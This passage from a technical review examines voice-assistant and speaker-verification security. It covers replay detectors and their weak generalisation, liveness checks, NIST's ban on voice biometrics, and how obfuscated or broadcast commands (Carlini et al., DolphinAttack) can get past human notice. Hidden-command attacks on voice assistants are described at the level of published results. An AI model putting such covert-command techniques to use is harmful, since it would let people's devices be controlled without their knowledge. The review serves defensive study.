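The main objection to replay detectors is that they learn the devices and rooms in their training data rather than what replay does to speech in general. The zeros in the RedDots files and the misleading rule about noise are examples of what can go wrong. Researchers have to test detectors on recordings from other conditions to find out how serious the problem is.

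In *Experimental Analysis of Features for Replay Attack Detection*, Font, Espín and Cano (2017) trained and tested detectors across two replay collections. They found it difficult to make a detector work in new conditions, but some combinations of features and classifiers gave consistent results. Their best system had an error rate of 10.52% on the 2017 challenge test, lower than that of the second-best entry submitted on time. These results are evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that a detector learns nothing that applies elsewhere.

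*Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (Neri and Virtanen, 2026) shows how much accuracy a detector can lose in an environment missing from its training data. The paper uses ReMASC, the collection of real replays recorded with several microphone arrays. One test included all four environments in the training data, while the other left one out and tested the detector there. The table gives the equal error rates, in percent, for the constant-Q detector and for M-ALRAD, a neural network that learns how to combine signals from several microphones.

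| Test environment | Constant-Q, familiar | Constant-Q, unfamiliar | M-ALRAD, familiar | M-ALRAD, unfamiliar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outdoors | 13.5 | 19.9 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| First indoor space | 17.4 | 39.9 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| Second indoor space | 21.3 | 34.6 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Moving vehicle | 22.1 | 48.9 | 14.0 | 24.2 |

On average, the error roughly doubled for both detectors in unfamiliar environments. The constant-Q detector was little better than guessing in the vehicle. M-ALRAD remained much more accurate, but its error in unfamiliar environments was about as high as the constant-Q detector's in familiar ones.

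The comparison covers only four environments, so one unusual place can have a large effect on the average. One device also recorded no live speech in the first indoor space because of a hardware fault. ReMASC contains only four playback devices, so a detector could face more unfamiliar equipment in real use than it did in this test.

Detectors of artificial speech have a similar problem. Masoudi Nezhad and Karimian (2026), in *Robust Spoofed Speech Detection via Temporal Pyramid Modeling*, reported an equal error rate of 3.87% on PartialSpoof, a collection of partly faked utterances, but 23.96% when they trained on a different collection of synthetic speech. Changing the kind of attack can reduce accuracy even more. Sahidullah and colleagues noted that detectors trained on synthetic and converted speech perform very poorly on replays.

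The objection is therefore largely correct about present detectors. The best entries in 2017 coped with many new configurations, which they could not have done without learning something general about replay. But much of the detectors' accuracy depends on familiar conditions, and an error rate measured on a single collection is likely to be lower than the rate elsewhere.

The traces of replay change with the environment, so *Domain-Incremental Learning for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that learns each new environment in turn while trying to retain what it learned in earlier ones. This suits a company that can collect examples wherever it installs a device. It is harder to apply to a smart speaker in a customer's kitchen, where live speech is plentiful but nobody has recorded and labelled any replays.

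## Checking that a person is speaking in front of the device

Liveness detection looks for a physical sign, missing from playback, that a person is talking in front of the device, whereas a replay detector looks for traces that playback adds to a voice, such as a second set of echoes. The definition of liveness detection in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers anatomical characteristics and voluntary or involuntary reactions that help show whether a sample comes from a living person present at the time.

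A liveness detector refuses an attempt if it finds no sign of a live speaker, so poor conditions can easily lock out genuine users. A detector that looks for traces of playback tends to fail differently, because it accepts an attempt if it finds no such traces.

Shiota, Villavicencio and colleagues (2015), in *Voice liveness detection algorithms based on pop noise caused by human breath*, expected artificial speech to become increasingly hard to tell from natural speech. They reasoned that replayed, synthetic and converted speech must all come out of a loudspeaker, so a single liveness check could work against all three. That reasoning doesn't cover signals inserted after the microphone.

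### Breath at the microphone

People release small bursts of air as they talk, especially on sounds such as "p". A burst that reaches a nearby microphone produces pop noise, the thump that broadcasters suppress with a pop filter. Pop noise appears in a recording as strong energy at very low frequencies, typically for 20 to 100 milliseconds, and loudspeakers reproduce it poorly.

Shiota and colleagues built two detectors for it. The first uses one microphone and looks for sudden rises in energy below 40 hertz, which is lower than the pitch of a voice. The second uses two microphones, one of them behind a pop filter, and calculates

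$$D(b,\omega) = F_p(b,\omega) - C(\omega)\,F_x(b,\omega).$$

In frame $b$ at frequency $\omega$, $F_p$ is the spectrum from the unfiltered microphone, $F_x$ is that from the filtered one, and $C$ corrects for other differences between the two. Ordinary speech should mostly cancel, leaving the breath noise $D$.

They tested both methods on 17 women reading Japanese sentences into three types of microphone. The attacks were synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker. *Voice Liveness Detection for Speaker Verification*, a follow-up by Shiota, Villavicencio and colleagues with the same women, combined the two methods by looking for low-frequency bursts in the subtracted signal. The table gives the equal error rates in percent.

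| Method | Headset microphone | Second microphone | Third microphone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One channel | 3.95 | 4.73 | 36.06 |
| Two channels | 5.88 | 29.11 | 45.52 |
| Combined | 2.35 | 0.95 | 26.61 |

The headset microphone was closest to the mouth and did fairly well with every method. Of the other two microphones, one was made for a camcorder and the other for a voice recorder. One of them did poorly with every method, but the two papers disagree about which.

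With the headset microphone, adding the two-channel detector to a speaker verifier lowered its equal error rate under attack from 6.61% to 4.28%, the same rate as without attacks. But these attacks had raised the error rate by only 2.33 percentage points, whereas replay raised it by more than 20 in some of the experiments described earlier. The result is therefore weak evidence that the detector protects against strong attacks.

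For replay, the follow-up paper showed only a few example waveforms. The one-channel method could still detect some breath noise after playback, but the two-channel subtraction removed it. This favours using two microphones, though a few examples can't establish an error rate.

*Voice liveness detection using phoneme-based pop-noise detector for speaker verification* (Mochizuki, Shiota and Kiya, 2018) noted that the performance of earlier detectors depended on the phrase as well as the microphone. It improved on those detectors by using the characteristics of the speech sounds associated with breath noise. This method suits text-dependent systems because the expected sounds are known in advance.

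Khoria, Patil and Patil (2023) observed in *On Significance of Constant-Q Transform for Pop Noise Detection* that voice has received less of this research than other biometrics such as the face and iris. Public data became available only in 2020, when Akimoto, Liew and colleagues, in *POCO*, released recordings made with a microphone array at various distances and positions. They paired live speech containing breath noise with corresponding recordings that lacked it. Testing on these pairs measures how well a detector finds breath noise, which is only part of detecting replay.

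### Vibration and movement

A throat microphone rests against the neck and picks up the vibration of the voice through the skin. A recording played across the room doesn't produce the same vibration in the user's neck, so the system can reject speech that arrives without it. *Protecting Voice Controlled Systems Using Sound Source Identification Based on Acoustic Cues* (Gong, 2018) describes VAuth, a system that applies the same principle with sensors in earbuds, glasses or necklaces.

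This is stronger evidence than breath in one respect, because it connects the command to the person wearing the sensor, while breath shows only that somebody is there. However, the user has to wear the sensor whenever they speak to the device, which Gong considered inconvenient.

Other systems avoid the wearable but have limits of their own. One uses Wi-Fi signals to detect people moving indoors and accepts commands only when it detects movement. As Gong pointed out, people often give commands while sitting still. Another uses a magnetometer to detect the magnetic field of a loudspeaker, but it works only up to about 10 centimetres. (Strictly speaking, this looks for the playback device rather than for a person.)

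A phone can also detect a moving mouth by emitting a high-frequency sound and measuring its reflections. If the lips move towards the phone at speed $v$, the frequency $f$ of the reflection rises by about

$$\Delta f = \frac{2vf}{c},$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound. A movement of 10 centimetres per second would shift a 20,000-hertz tone by about 12 hertz. Biometric Update's *Researchers explore continuous liveness detection for voice biometrics* describes a system of this kind, VoiceGesture, which its developers tested with 21 participants. It needs no extra hardware, but the phone presumably has to be near the face for the reflections to be clear.

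### What several microphones can measure

A smart speaker on a shelf is too far away to detect a person's breath and isn't in contact with their body, but it usually has several microphones. Sound from one side reaches the nearer microphones first, while sound from straight ahead reaches them all at once. If two microphones are 9 centimetres apart, the delay between them can be as long as 0.26 milliseconds, or about 13 samples at a sampling rate of 48 kilohertz. The device can use these delays to estimate the direction of the source.

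The shape of a sound source is more informative than its direction, which is little help alone because a loudspeaker can stand anywhere a person can. A voice leaves the mouth and spreads around a head and body, while a loudspeaker's sound comes from a vibrating surface, usually in a box. Both radiate some frequencies more strongly in some directions than in others, but in different patterns. A microphone array in one place can't measure the whole pattern, because it receives only the sound sent towards it and reflections of sound sent in other directions.

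An early system called CaField used two microphones and took the logarithm of the ratio between their signals, $\log(y_1/y_2)$. This cancels much of what the signals share, including the words. But the ratio also changes when the phone moves, so the user had to hold it close to the face in a fixed way. Meng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, report that CaField worked poorly beyond 40 centimetres.

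Their own system, ArrayID, uses the ring of microphones found in many smart speakers. They modelled the signal at microphone $k$ as

$$y_k = C e^{-\alpha d_k}s,$$

where $s$ is the sound at the source, $d_k$ is its distance from the microphone, $\alpha$ is the rate at which air absorbs it, and $C$ is a constant. Taking logarithms and then the standard deviation across the microphones leaves

$$\operatorname{std}(\log y_k) = \alpha\,\sigma_d,$$

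where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the distances. When the talker walks around a ring, different microphones become the near ones, but the spread of distances stays almost the same. In a simulation with six microphones, $\sigma_d$ hardly changed as the talker moved between 1 and 3 metres away and through a quarter of a circle. With two microphones it varied from zero to about 7 centimetres.

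This model explains the measurement's stability better than its ability to separate people from loudspeakers. Meng and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as depending on the source, but air absorbs a given frequency at the same rate whether a person or a loudspeaker produced it, and it absorbs almost nothing over a few centimetres. The shape of the source is a more plausible explanation for the separation, but the model treats the source as a point.

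### ArrayID's results

Meng and colleagues tested ArrayID, which combines the array measurement with other features of the spectrum in a small neural network. They recorded 20 people giving commands from 0.6 to 2.4 metres away, then replayed the commands from the same positions through 14 devices. ArrayID wrongly accepted 13 of 22,539 replays and refused 40 of 10,241 genuine commands, an accuracy of 99.84%.

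This test used half the recordings for training and half for testing, so the network had already trained on examples of the same people and playback devices. Further tests used different conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Main test | 99.84 |
| Another room | 99.30 |
| Talker or playback device moving | 98.2 |
| Background noise at 45 decibels | 98.8 |
| Background noise at 65 decibels | 86.3 |
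| Users missing from the training data | 92.97 |

The drop in accuracy for new users is the most worrying of these results because it occurred without any added noise. Accuracy was still above 95% for 11 of the 20 people, but it fell to 74.53% for one. Meng and colleagues describe such drops as an open problem for liveness detection generally.

A new user can reduce the problem by enrolling, without supplying replays of their own voice. When 18 users each contributed only genuine commands, with replays taken from the others, ArrayID still detected 99.68% of the replays.

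The main test also seems to have been fairly easy. A one-microphone method reached 98.81% on the same recordings, so the array added about one percentage point. The gap was much larger on 12,023 recordings from ReMASC, the public collection of replays recorded with several arrays, where ArrayID reached 97.78% and the one-microphone method reached 84.37%.

However, accuracy can be misleading on such data because replays make up 83% of ReMASC as a whole. A detector that labelled every recording a replay would be right 83% of the time. If the 12,023 recordings had a similar mix, the one-microphone method was barely more accurate than such a detector.

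### Acoustic maps and ReMASC

ReMASC contains 9,240 genuine and 45,472 replayed recordings of 55 speakers. It uses four arrays, with two, four, six and seven microphones. The two smaller arrays are straight lines and the two larger ones are hexagons, with the seventh microphone in the centre of the largest.

In 2026 Neri and Virtanen used this collection to test a detector based on acoustic maps. An acoustic map shows how much sound seems to arrive from each direction. To make one, the detector takes a possible direction, calculates the delays that sound from there would have at each microphone, removes those delays and adds the signals. If sound did come from that direction, the signals line up and reinforce one another. Otherwise they partly cancel. In symbols, the strength at frequency $f$ and time $t$ from horizontal angle $\alpha$ and vertical angle $\beta$ is

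$$\left|\sum_k X_k(f,t)\,e^{2\pi i f\,\tau_k(\alpha,\beta)}\right|^2.$$

$X_k$ is the signal at microphone $k$, and $\tau_k$ is the delay at that microphone for sound from the given direction. The exponential removes this delay before the sum adds the signals. The detector repeats this for 91 horizontal and 41 vertical angles, or 3,731 directions, and averages the results over time within broad frequency bands. This produces a small image for each band, and a neural network classifies the set of images as live or replayed.

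The network has only about 6,000 trainable parameters. M-ALRAD, the multi-microphone network described earlier, has about 300,000, and a network from ReMASC's creators has about a million. A small network suits a cheap device that has to respond quickly, but this one was usually less accurate. These are the equal error rates, in percent, with a separate model trained for each array.

| Detector | 2 microphones | 4 microphones | 6 microphones | 7 microphones |
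|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReMASC network, one channel | 16.6 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 27.5 |
| ReMASC network, all channels | 14.9 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.8 |
| M-ALRAD | 5.2 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| Acoustic maps | 21.6 | 19.9 | 10.1 | 19.7 |

Using all the channels helped the ReMASC network on every array, which is good evidence that the differences between microphones contain useful information. It is less clear that adding microphones always helps. Neri and Virtanen argue that larger arrays gave their detector lower error rates, but the seven-microphone array did no better than the four-microphone one, and M-ALRAD did best with only two. The arrays also differ in other ways. For example, the seven-microphone device recorded at 16 kilohertz and the others at 44.1, so it captured none of the highest frequencies.

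The acoustic-map detector performed poorly in environments it had not been trained on. When Neri and Virtanen left one environment out of the training data and tested the detector there, the equal error rate rose from 13.9% to 27.1% outdoors, from 19.2% to 41.6% in the first indoor space, from 11.9% to 28.3% in the second, and from 21.7% to 43.2% in a vehicle. The average in unfamiliar environments was about 35%, almost the same as for the constant-Q detector, which uses no directional information. M-ALRAD averaged about 18% in the same test.

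### Distance, noise and refused users

Distance weakens each of these signs. Breath spreads out and slows down soon after leaving the mouth, and the differences between an array's microphones shrink as the talker moves away. Sound pressure from a small source is inversely proportional to distance, so if a talker is 0.6 metres from the centre of an array 10 centimetres wide, the nearest microphone receives sound about 1.4 decibels stronger than the farthest. At 2.4 metres the difference is about 0.4 decibels.

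Reflections also make up more of the sound as the talker moves away, because the direct sound weakens while the reverberation stays at roughly the same level. The array's measurements then depend more on the room, which probably explains much of the trouble with acoustic maps, since the same person produces a different map in a different room. Background noise adds its own pattern of differences and can mask the small ones the check relies on.

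ArrayID performed far better in a new environment than acoustic maps did, but the tests were very different. Meng and colleagues moved the experiment to one other room and used a single playback device, while the ReMASC tests included moving from indoor recordings to a vehicle.

These weaknesses also lead detectors to refuse genuine commands. In its main test, ArrayID refused one genuine command in 256. At that rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have one refused about every two weeks, which most people would tolerate. Almost nobody would tolerate a detector with an equal error rate between 27% and 43%, because it would refuse at least a quarter of genuine commands. Lowering the threshold would reduce these refusals, but the detector would then accept even more replays.

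Enrolment also takes time. ArrayID reached 99.14% accuracy with about 51 commands from each user, or less than three minutes of speech, but reaching 99.84% took about 263 commands and 13 minutes. Guests may not have enrolled at all, so an assistant that answers anybody would have to apply the check to the people for whom ArrayID was least accurate.

### Voice in official guidance

NIST's 2025 guidelines for online services run by US federal agencies prohibit voice as proof of identity, stating that "biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". This prohibition was new in the 2025 revision. The guidelines require attack detection for face recognition and recommend it for fingerprints and irises, but they do not allow voice even with a good replay or liveness detector.

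NIST's reasons for limiting the use of biometrics apply especially well to voice. A false acceptance rate measured on ordinary impostors doesn't account for deliberate impersonation, the weakness that the replay experiments exposed. Biometric characteristics also aren't secrets, since other people can often obtain them online or without consent.

The guidelines don't bind private banks or makers of smart speakers, but they have some influence outside government. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for the new version. A company that wants this certification for its log-in system presumably can't rely on voice comparison.

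Even the biometrics that NIST allows must accompany a physical authenticator, meaning something the user has, such as a security key. The numbers show why. NIST recommends that a biometric system accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks in testing, and allows up to ten consecutive failures before a delay if the system has adequate attack detection. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

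$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 52\%.$$

Repeated attempts with the same fake are not really independent, so the true figure may be much lower. But a detector that seems strong against a single attempt can still protect poorly on its own.

A security key typically proves that it is present by using a stored secret to answer a new random challenge. A recording of an earlier answer is useless because the next challenge will be different. Asking a person to say random numbers applies the same idea to speech, but it depends on the voice being hard to copy, whereas the secret in a security key never has to leave the key.

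In the earlier example, a verifier accepted 80% of replays on its own and 8% with a detector added. If one attacker in 100 also has the victim's security key, 0.08% of attacks succeed. If the detector fails completely, the rate rises to 0.8%, compared with 80% without the second factor.

This calculation assumes that having a recording and having the key are unrelated, which is reasonable for a stranger but less so for someone who lives with the victim. A second factor also suits a bank better than a smart speaker, because presenting a security key is too much trouble for turning on a lamp, though it may be worth it for a purchase or a door lock.

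## Why people nearby notice a command played aloud

Many voice assistants carry out ordinary requests without a security key or a liveness check, but when an attacker plays a command aloud to one of them, people in the room can hear it too. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Hidden Voice Commands* that simple attacks of this kind "will be conspicuous", because an owner who overhears the command may recognise it as unwanted and cancel it.

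A device can act on spoken words only if they reach its microphone clearly enough above the background noise. Sound spreads through the room, so much the same sound reaches anyone nearby. Whether those people realise what is happening depends on their attention as well as their hearing, and there is much less evidence about that.

### How loud a command has to be

Sound level compares the pressure of a sound, $p$, with a fixed reference pressure, $p_0$, on a logarithmic scale:

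$$L = 20\log_{10}\frac{p}{p_0}\ \text{decibels}.$$

The reference pressure is 20 micropascals, roughly the quietest sound a young person with undamaged hearing can detect. An increase of 20 decibels multiplies the pressure by ten, and an increase of 6 decibels roughly doubles it. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives typical levels of 40 decibels for a soft whisper five feet away, 60 for conversation at three feet and 90 for a boiler room.

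Carlini and colleagues played commands through loudspeakers about three metres from two smartphones in a conference room. Next to the phones, the commands measured about 88 decibels, just below OSHA's figure for a boiler room, and the background measured about 53. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the level of the wanted sound minus the level of the background, was therefore about 35 decibels, so the commands had about 56 times the sound pressure of the background.

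In open space, the level falls by 6 decibels each time the distance from a small source doubles:

$$L(r) = L(r_0) - 20\log_{10}\frac{r}{r_0}.$$

A command that measures 88 decibels at three metres would measure about 82 at six metres, still 29 decibels above background noise of 53. By the same formula, it would fall to the background level at about 170 metres.

Levels fall more slowly indoors because the reflections stay at roughly the same strength while the direct sound weakens. The two are equal at the critical distance, which for a source that radiates evenly is approximately

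$$r_c \approx 0.057\sqrt{\frac{V}{T}}\ \text{metres},$$

where $V$ is the room's volume in cubic metres and $T$ is its reverberation time in seconds. The conference room measured 12 by 6 by 2.5 metres, or 180 cubic metres. If its reverberation time was half a second, a plausible value for a furnished room, the critical distance was about 1.1 metres. Going from three metres to six would then lower the level by only about 0.4 decibels, instead of 6. This estimate assumes that reflections fill the room evenly, which they seldom do in a long room with a low ceiling, so the real drop was probably somewhere between the two figures. Either way, a person at the far end of the table would have heard the command almost as loudly as the phones received it.

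An attacker might not need 88 decibels. Carlini and colleagues found that the phones failed to recognise speech less than 5 decibels above the background noise. With a background of 53 decibels, a command would have to reach the phone at a level of at least about 58 decibels, which is close to that of ordinary conversation.

The phones also failed when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away. Loudness alone can't explain this limit, because moving from 3 to 3.5 metres lowers the sound level by at most 1.3 decibels, which would have left the command more than 30 decibels above the background. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the recognition software was designed to discard distant sounds. If so, the limit applies to those phones and their 2016 software, and is little evidence of how a smart speaker designed to pick up speech from across a room would perform.

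### What listeners can make out

People can understand speech in more noise than those phones could. In *Relationships Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Listening Accuracy and Effort* (2025), Wiggins, Stacey and colleagues played short sentences in steady noise to 67 people, 25 of whom had some hearing loss. Listeners understood nearly all the sentences at signal-to-noise ratios of 4 decibels and above. In a Dutch test described in *NAL-NL2 Prescriptive Targets for Bone Conduction Devices*, young people with normal hearing typically get half the words right at −5.5 decibels, when the noise is stronger than the speech.

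At the phones' limit of 5 decibels, an attentive person hearing the same sound should have understood almost everything. This comparison is only approximate, because the listening tests used steady noise while the phone tests used noise recorded in places such as a casino and a shopping mall. Speech recognition has also improved a lot since 2016, so the gap between people and devices has probably narrowed.

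Carlini and colleagues tested people and phones on the same three commands. They raised the background noise to 73 decibels, which reduced the signal-to-noise ratio to 15, and counted how often the phones recognised each command. They also paid online workers to transcribe recordings of the commands, and judged whether each transcription had the right meaning. They tested both ordinary versions and obfuscated ones, which they had altered to be hard for people to understand but still recognisable to the phones. The results are percentages of attempts that succeeded.

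| Command | Ordinary: phones | Ordinary: people | Obfuscated: phones | Obfuscated: people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "OK Google" | 90 | 89 | 95 | 22 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75 | 69 | 45 | 24 |
| "Call 911" | 90 | 87 | 40 | 94 |

Across the three ordinary commands, people understood 81% and the phones recognised 85%. This supports the basic argument, because a command clear enough for the phones was usually clear enough for a person too. Each phone figure comes from 40 attempts, so the difference between 90% and 95% for "OK Google" is two attempts. The figures for people seem to come from 65 to 114 transcriptions of each version, with four of the researchers judging each one.

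People understood the obfuscated "Call 911" more often than the ordinary version, while the phones recognised it less than half as often, so it failed as an attack. The researchers had believed it was unintelligible. They already knew the words, which makes it hard to judge how a recording sounds to somebody else. They suggested that American listeners may also have recognised such a familiar phrase quickly.

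Listeners often caught part of a command without understanding it. For the obfuscated "Turn on airplane mode", 47% of transcriptions matched at least half of the command when compared by individual speech sounds, but the researchers judged only 24% to have the right meaning. Hearing a fragment might be enough to make somebody look at their phone, but the experiment did not test this.

Carlini and colleagues also made commands for one open-source speech recogniser whose workings they knew completely. It correctly recognised 82 of 100 playings, with the loudspeaker half a metre away and almost no background noise. When people transcribed the commands, the researchers judged that one of the 377 transcriptions had the right meaning, while people transcribed 74% of ordinary speech correctly in the same test.

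In a further test, workers were asked to transcribe recordings in which one of these obfuscated commands came between two ordinary phrases. Only 24% tried to transcribe the command. The others presumably heard something, since they were listening closely enough to transcribe the recording, but they did not treat it as speech.

A person can therefore hear a command without understanding it, or understand it without recognising it as an attack. Most workers in the last test seem to have heard a noise and ignored it. Nearly all of them understood the obfuscated "Call 911", but someone who hears those words at home may think they come from a television drama. Nobody asked the workers whether they thought a recording was meant to control a device.

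The workers' task also differed from ordinary life. They knew that the recordings might be distorted, could replay them, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that a real owner, who might hear the command only once, would understand less. However, an owner may also see the device react, a cue the workers did not have.

### Lights, replies and confirmation

A person who misses the command may still notice its effects. A smart speaker typically lights up when it detects its wake word, and it answers aloud. The command may also turn on a lamp or start music. These cues don't depend on how clear the command was, so they could also reveal a command that sounded like noise or that nobody could hear.

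Carlini and colleagues considered a defence in which a device beeps, vibrates or flashes a light whenever it accepts a voice command. They thought a beep could fail mainly because the attacker might cover it up or the owner might get used to it and ignore it.

Covering it with a loud noise would itself attract attention. Cancelling it with an opposite sound wave is extremely difficult, because the two waves must line up at both of the listener's ears at once. If they have equal strength but are out of step by an angle $\phi$ (in radians), the fraction of the sound pressure that remains is

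$$2\left|\sin\frac{\phi}{2}\right|.$$

Cancelling 90% of a 1,000-hertz beep requires a phase error of no more than 0.1 radians, or about half a centimetre of travel through the air. The paper gives a tolerance of three inches, but this seems to be a mistake, since an error that large would make the beep louder. The owner can spoil the cancellation just by turning their head. The device could also use its own microphone to check that the beep was audible.

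The more serious problem is that people may get used to notifications and ignore them. Carlini and colleagues cited several studies in which people ignored security warnings on computers, and saw little reason to expect them to pay more attention to voice notifications, though they did not test this on users. They still thought notifications worth considering because they require so little, but only where somebody is present and can undo what the command did, so a notification is of limited use if the command has already sent a message.

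Asking for spoken confirmation is stronger in principle because the device does nothing until somebody responds, but a fixed answer such as "yes" offers little protection from a deliberate attacker, who can supply the answer as well as the command. A random question, like the random number phrases used in speaker verification, is harder to prepare for, but software that recognises the question might answer it.

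Carlini and colleagues tested whether audio CAPTCHAs, spoken puzzles intended to be easy for people and hard for computers, could solve this problem. They ran 50 puzzles from each of two systems then in use through Google's speech recogniser. It transcribed more than two thirds of one system's puzzles perfectly and more than half of the other's, and it got about 80% of each system's puzzles at least mostly right. People often found such puzzles hard to understand. Speech recognition has improved since then, which can only have weakened this defence.

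The two defences that Carlini and colleagues considered most promising do not rely on people, but they address only obfuscated commands. One deletes a small random part of the sound before recognition. Deleting 8% reduced correct recognition of obfuscated speech from 41.74% to 26.60%, and that of ordinary speech by about one percentage point. Deleting 20% reduced correct recognition of obfuscated speech to 7.49%, but it also reduced that of ordinary speech by more than 14 points.

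The other defence is a classifier that detected 99.8% of obfuscated commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of ordinary ones. It caught only 69.3% of the commands made for the open-source recogniser, but its training data had included none of those commands. Neither defence would do much to stop a plain recording of somebody saying "turn on airplane mode", because both aim to let normal speech through, and the tests used recordings as normal speech. People in the room therefore remain one of the main safeguards against an ordinary replayed command.

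### Commands broadcast to the public

Advertisers and broadcasters have set off voice assistants in many homes at once. On 12 April 2017, Burger King announced a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor playing an employee said, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Kell (2017) reported in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* that Google Home speakers near a television would read out the start of Wikipedia's entry on the Whopper. Google had no part in the campaign.

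People noticed the advertisement straight away. According to the BBC's *Burger King advert sabotaged on Wikipedia*, members of the public edited the Wikipedia entry to call the Whopper the "worst hamburger product" and list cyanide among the ingredients. Others objected to the advertisement intruding into their homes. The advertisement soon stopped triggering the speakers, apparently because Google had blocked it, but Burger King then broadcast a revised version that worked.

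People learned what the Burger King advertisement did by hearing smart speakers answer it, so they noticed too late to prevent the response. This delay did little harm because the command was a question about a hamburger. The case is also a poor model for a covert attack, since Burger King wanted people to notice.

In October 2017, a viewer's Echo Dot in Britain started an order for cat food after a character in an Amazon television advertisement asked Alexa to reorder some. The viewer immediately cancelled the order and complained to the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising. The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018) describes the resulting ruling as the regulator's first on a television advertisement that accidentally activated a voice assistant.

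The ASA rejected the complaint. Amazon had marked the advertisement so that Echo devices would ignore it. The marking failed, but customers still had to confirm a purchase, and Amazon said it would have cancelled the unconfirmed order automatically. The regulator concluded that a purchase could not go through without the account owner's knowledge. That conclusion is reasonable for an accident, because the advertisement did not also confirm the order. It is less convincing for a deliberate attack, given Carlini and colleagues' point about fixed confirmations.

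Amazon can also limit responses to broadcasts it did not expect. According to Fortune (2018), the company says its servers detect the same sound arriving from many devices, make an audio fingerprint of it, and prevent 80% to 90% of devices from responding. A broadcast that would otherwise set off a million devices would still set off 100,000 to 200,000. Some speaker verifiers similarly use stored recordings to recognise copies. Amazon's method presumably works because a broadcast produces many copies at once, unlike a command played in a single home.

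An audience can hear a command without realising what the command has done, as happened more recently at Meta's Connect conference in September 2025. A chef demonstrating the company's smart glasses said, "Hey Meta, start Live AI." The assistant started, but then kept giving the wrong answer. Mark Zuckerberg blamed the Wi-Fi on stage, as Lutz (2025) reported the next day in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo*.

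Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later gave a different explanation. According to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025), the venue's loudspeakers had carried the command to every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. They all started Live AI, and their traffic overloaded the server Meta had set aside for the demonstration. UploadVR pointed out that a voice check could have prevented this, but that Meta's assistant did not yet have one. The command was loud, clear and harmless in context, so listeners had little reason to think it was instructing anybody else's glasses.

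These cases cannot show how often people notice broadcast commands, because reporters and regulators hear about a command only after somebody has noticed something wrong.

### When people do not notice

In *Your Voice Assistant is Mine*, an attack paper, Diao, Liu and colleagues (2014) also acknowledged that the victim might hear a command played to a phone and interrupt it. This supports the idea that audible commands are risky for an attacker, but they did not measure how often a victim would intervene.

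A command played aloud may go unnoticed because nobody is nearby, or because the people in the room are concentrating on something else. Psychologists call the failure to notice an audible sound while attending to something else inattentional deafness. Dalton and Fraenkel (2012), in *Gorillas we have missed*, studied it with a recorded scene in which two women wrapped a present while two men prepared food and drink. Participants followed one of the two conversations. Partway through, another man walked through the scene repeatedly saying, "I am a gorilla."

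In one version, he passed on the same side as the women, but 55% of the people following their conversation still failed to notice him, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The researchers described his voice as clearly noticeable under normal listening conditions.

Music can produce the same effect. *The dual system model of distraction*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which people heard a piece of music that ended with an unexpected electric guitar solo. Only one of the non-musicians who counted the drum beats noticed the guitar, while more than half of those who just listened mentioned it.

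These results weaken the inference from "people can hear it" to "people will notice it", but they don't measure how often people notice voice commands. A command that begins with a familiar wake word may attract more attention than a strange phrase in a recorded scene, and the device's light or reply gives people another chance to notice. However, people who live with a voice assistant often hear others in the household say the wake word, so they may have learned to ignore it.

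For a bystander to stop a command, several things have to go right. The chance that all of them do is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P_{\text{present}} \times P_{\text{hears}} \times P_{\text{understands}} \times P_{\text{suspects}} \times P_{\text{acts in time}},$$

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probabilities are 60%, 80%, 90%, 70% and 50%. Somebody would then recognise the attack about 30% of the time and stop it about 15% of the time, although none of the individual steps is especially unlikely. The formula leaves out people who miss the command but notice the device's reaction, so the real chance would be somewhat higher.

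Carlini and colleagues measured only the third of these probabilities, understanding, and only in people who were paid to listen. Later work on hidden commands has tended to assume, rather than measure, what bystanders will do. For example, *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition and speaker identification, states that people will "(hopefully)" ignore distorted commands as mere noise.

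There is a strong acoustic argument that an attentive person in the same room will notice a command played aloud, but how often people notice in everyday life is largely unknown. None of the experiments on commands described here tested this directly. A direct test would put unsuspecting people in a room with a working assistant, play a command while they cooked or talked, and record who noticed, what they thought had happened and whether they intervened.

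### Recordings played into a telephone

The argument that people nearby would notice hardly applies to a replay attack on a bank's telephone verifier. The attacker can call from anywhere and play the recording into their own phone. The customer whose voice was recorded is not on the call, and if an automated system answers, there may be no bystander at either end.

A human agent on the line might notice something odd, and Wu and Li doubted that a replay would work in a live conversation. But the agent lacks the account owner's best clue, because the owner knows whether they made the request. A bank can alert the owner by sending a message about the log-in or payment. Like the beep that Carlini and colleagues considered, the message helps only if the owner notices it in time, in this case while the bank can still reverse the transaction.

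Loud playback is therefore a drawback mainly for someone attacking a voice assistant in an occupied room, where being overheard can spoil the attack. Carlini and colleagues started from this problem and asked whether a device could obey a command that its owner would not understand, or perhaps even notice.

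## The quieter channels that researchers studied next

The distorted commands that Carlini and colleagues made were hard to understand, but Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) noted in *DolphinAttack* that such commands "are nonetheless audible and remain conspicuous". They asked whether a device could obey a command that people could not hear at all. If it could, designers could no longer assume that an alert user would notice somebody misusing a voice assistant.

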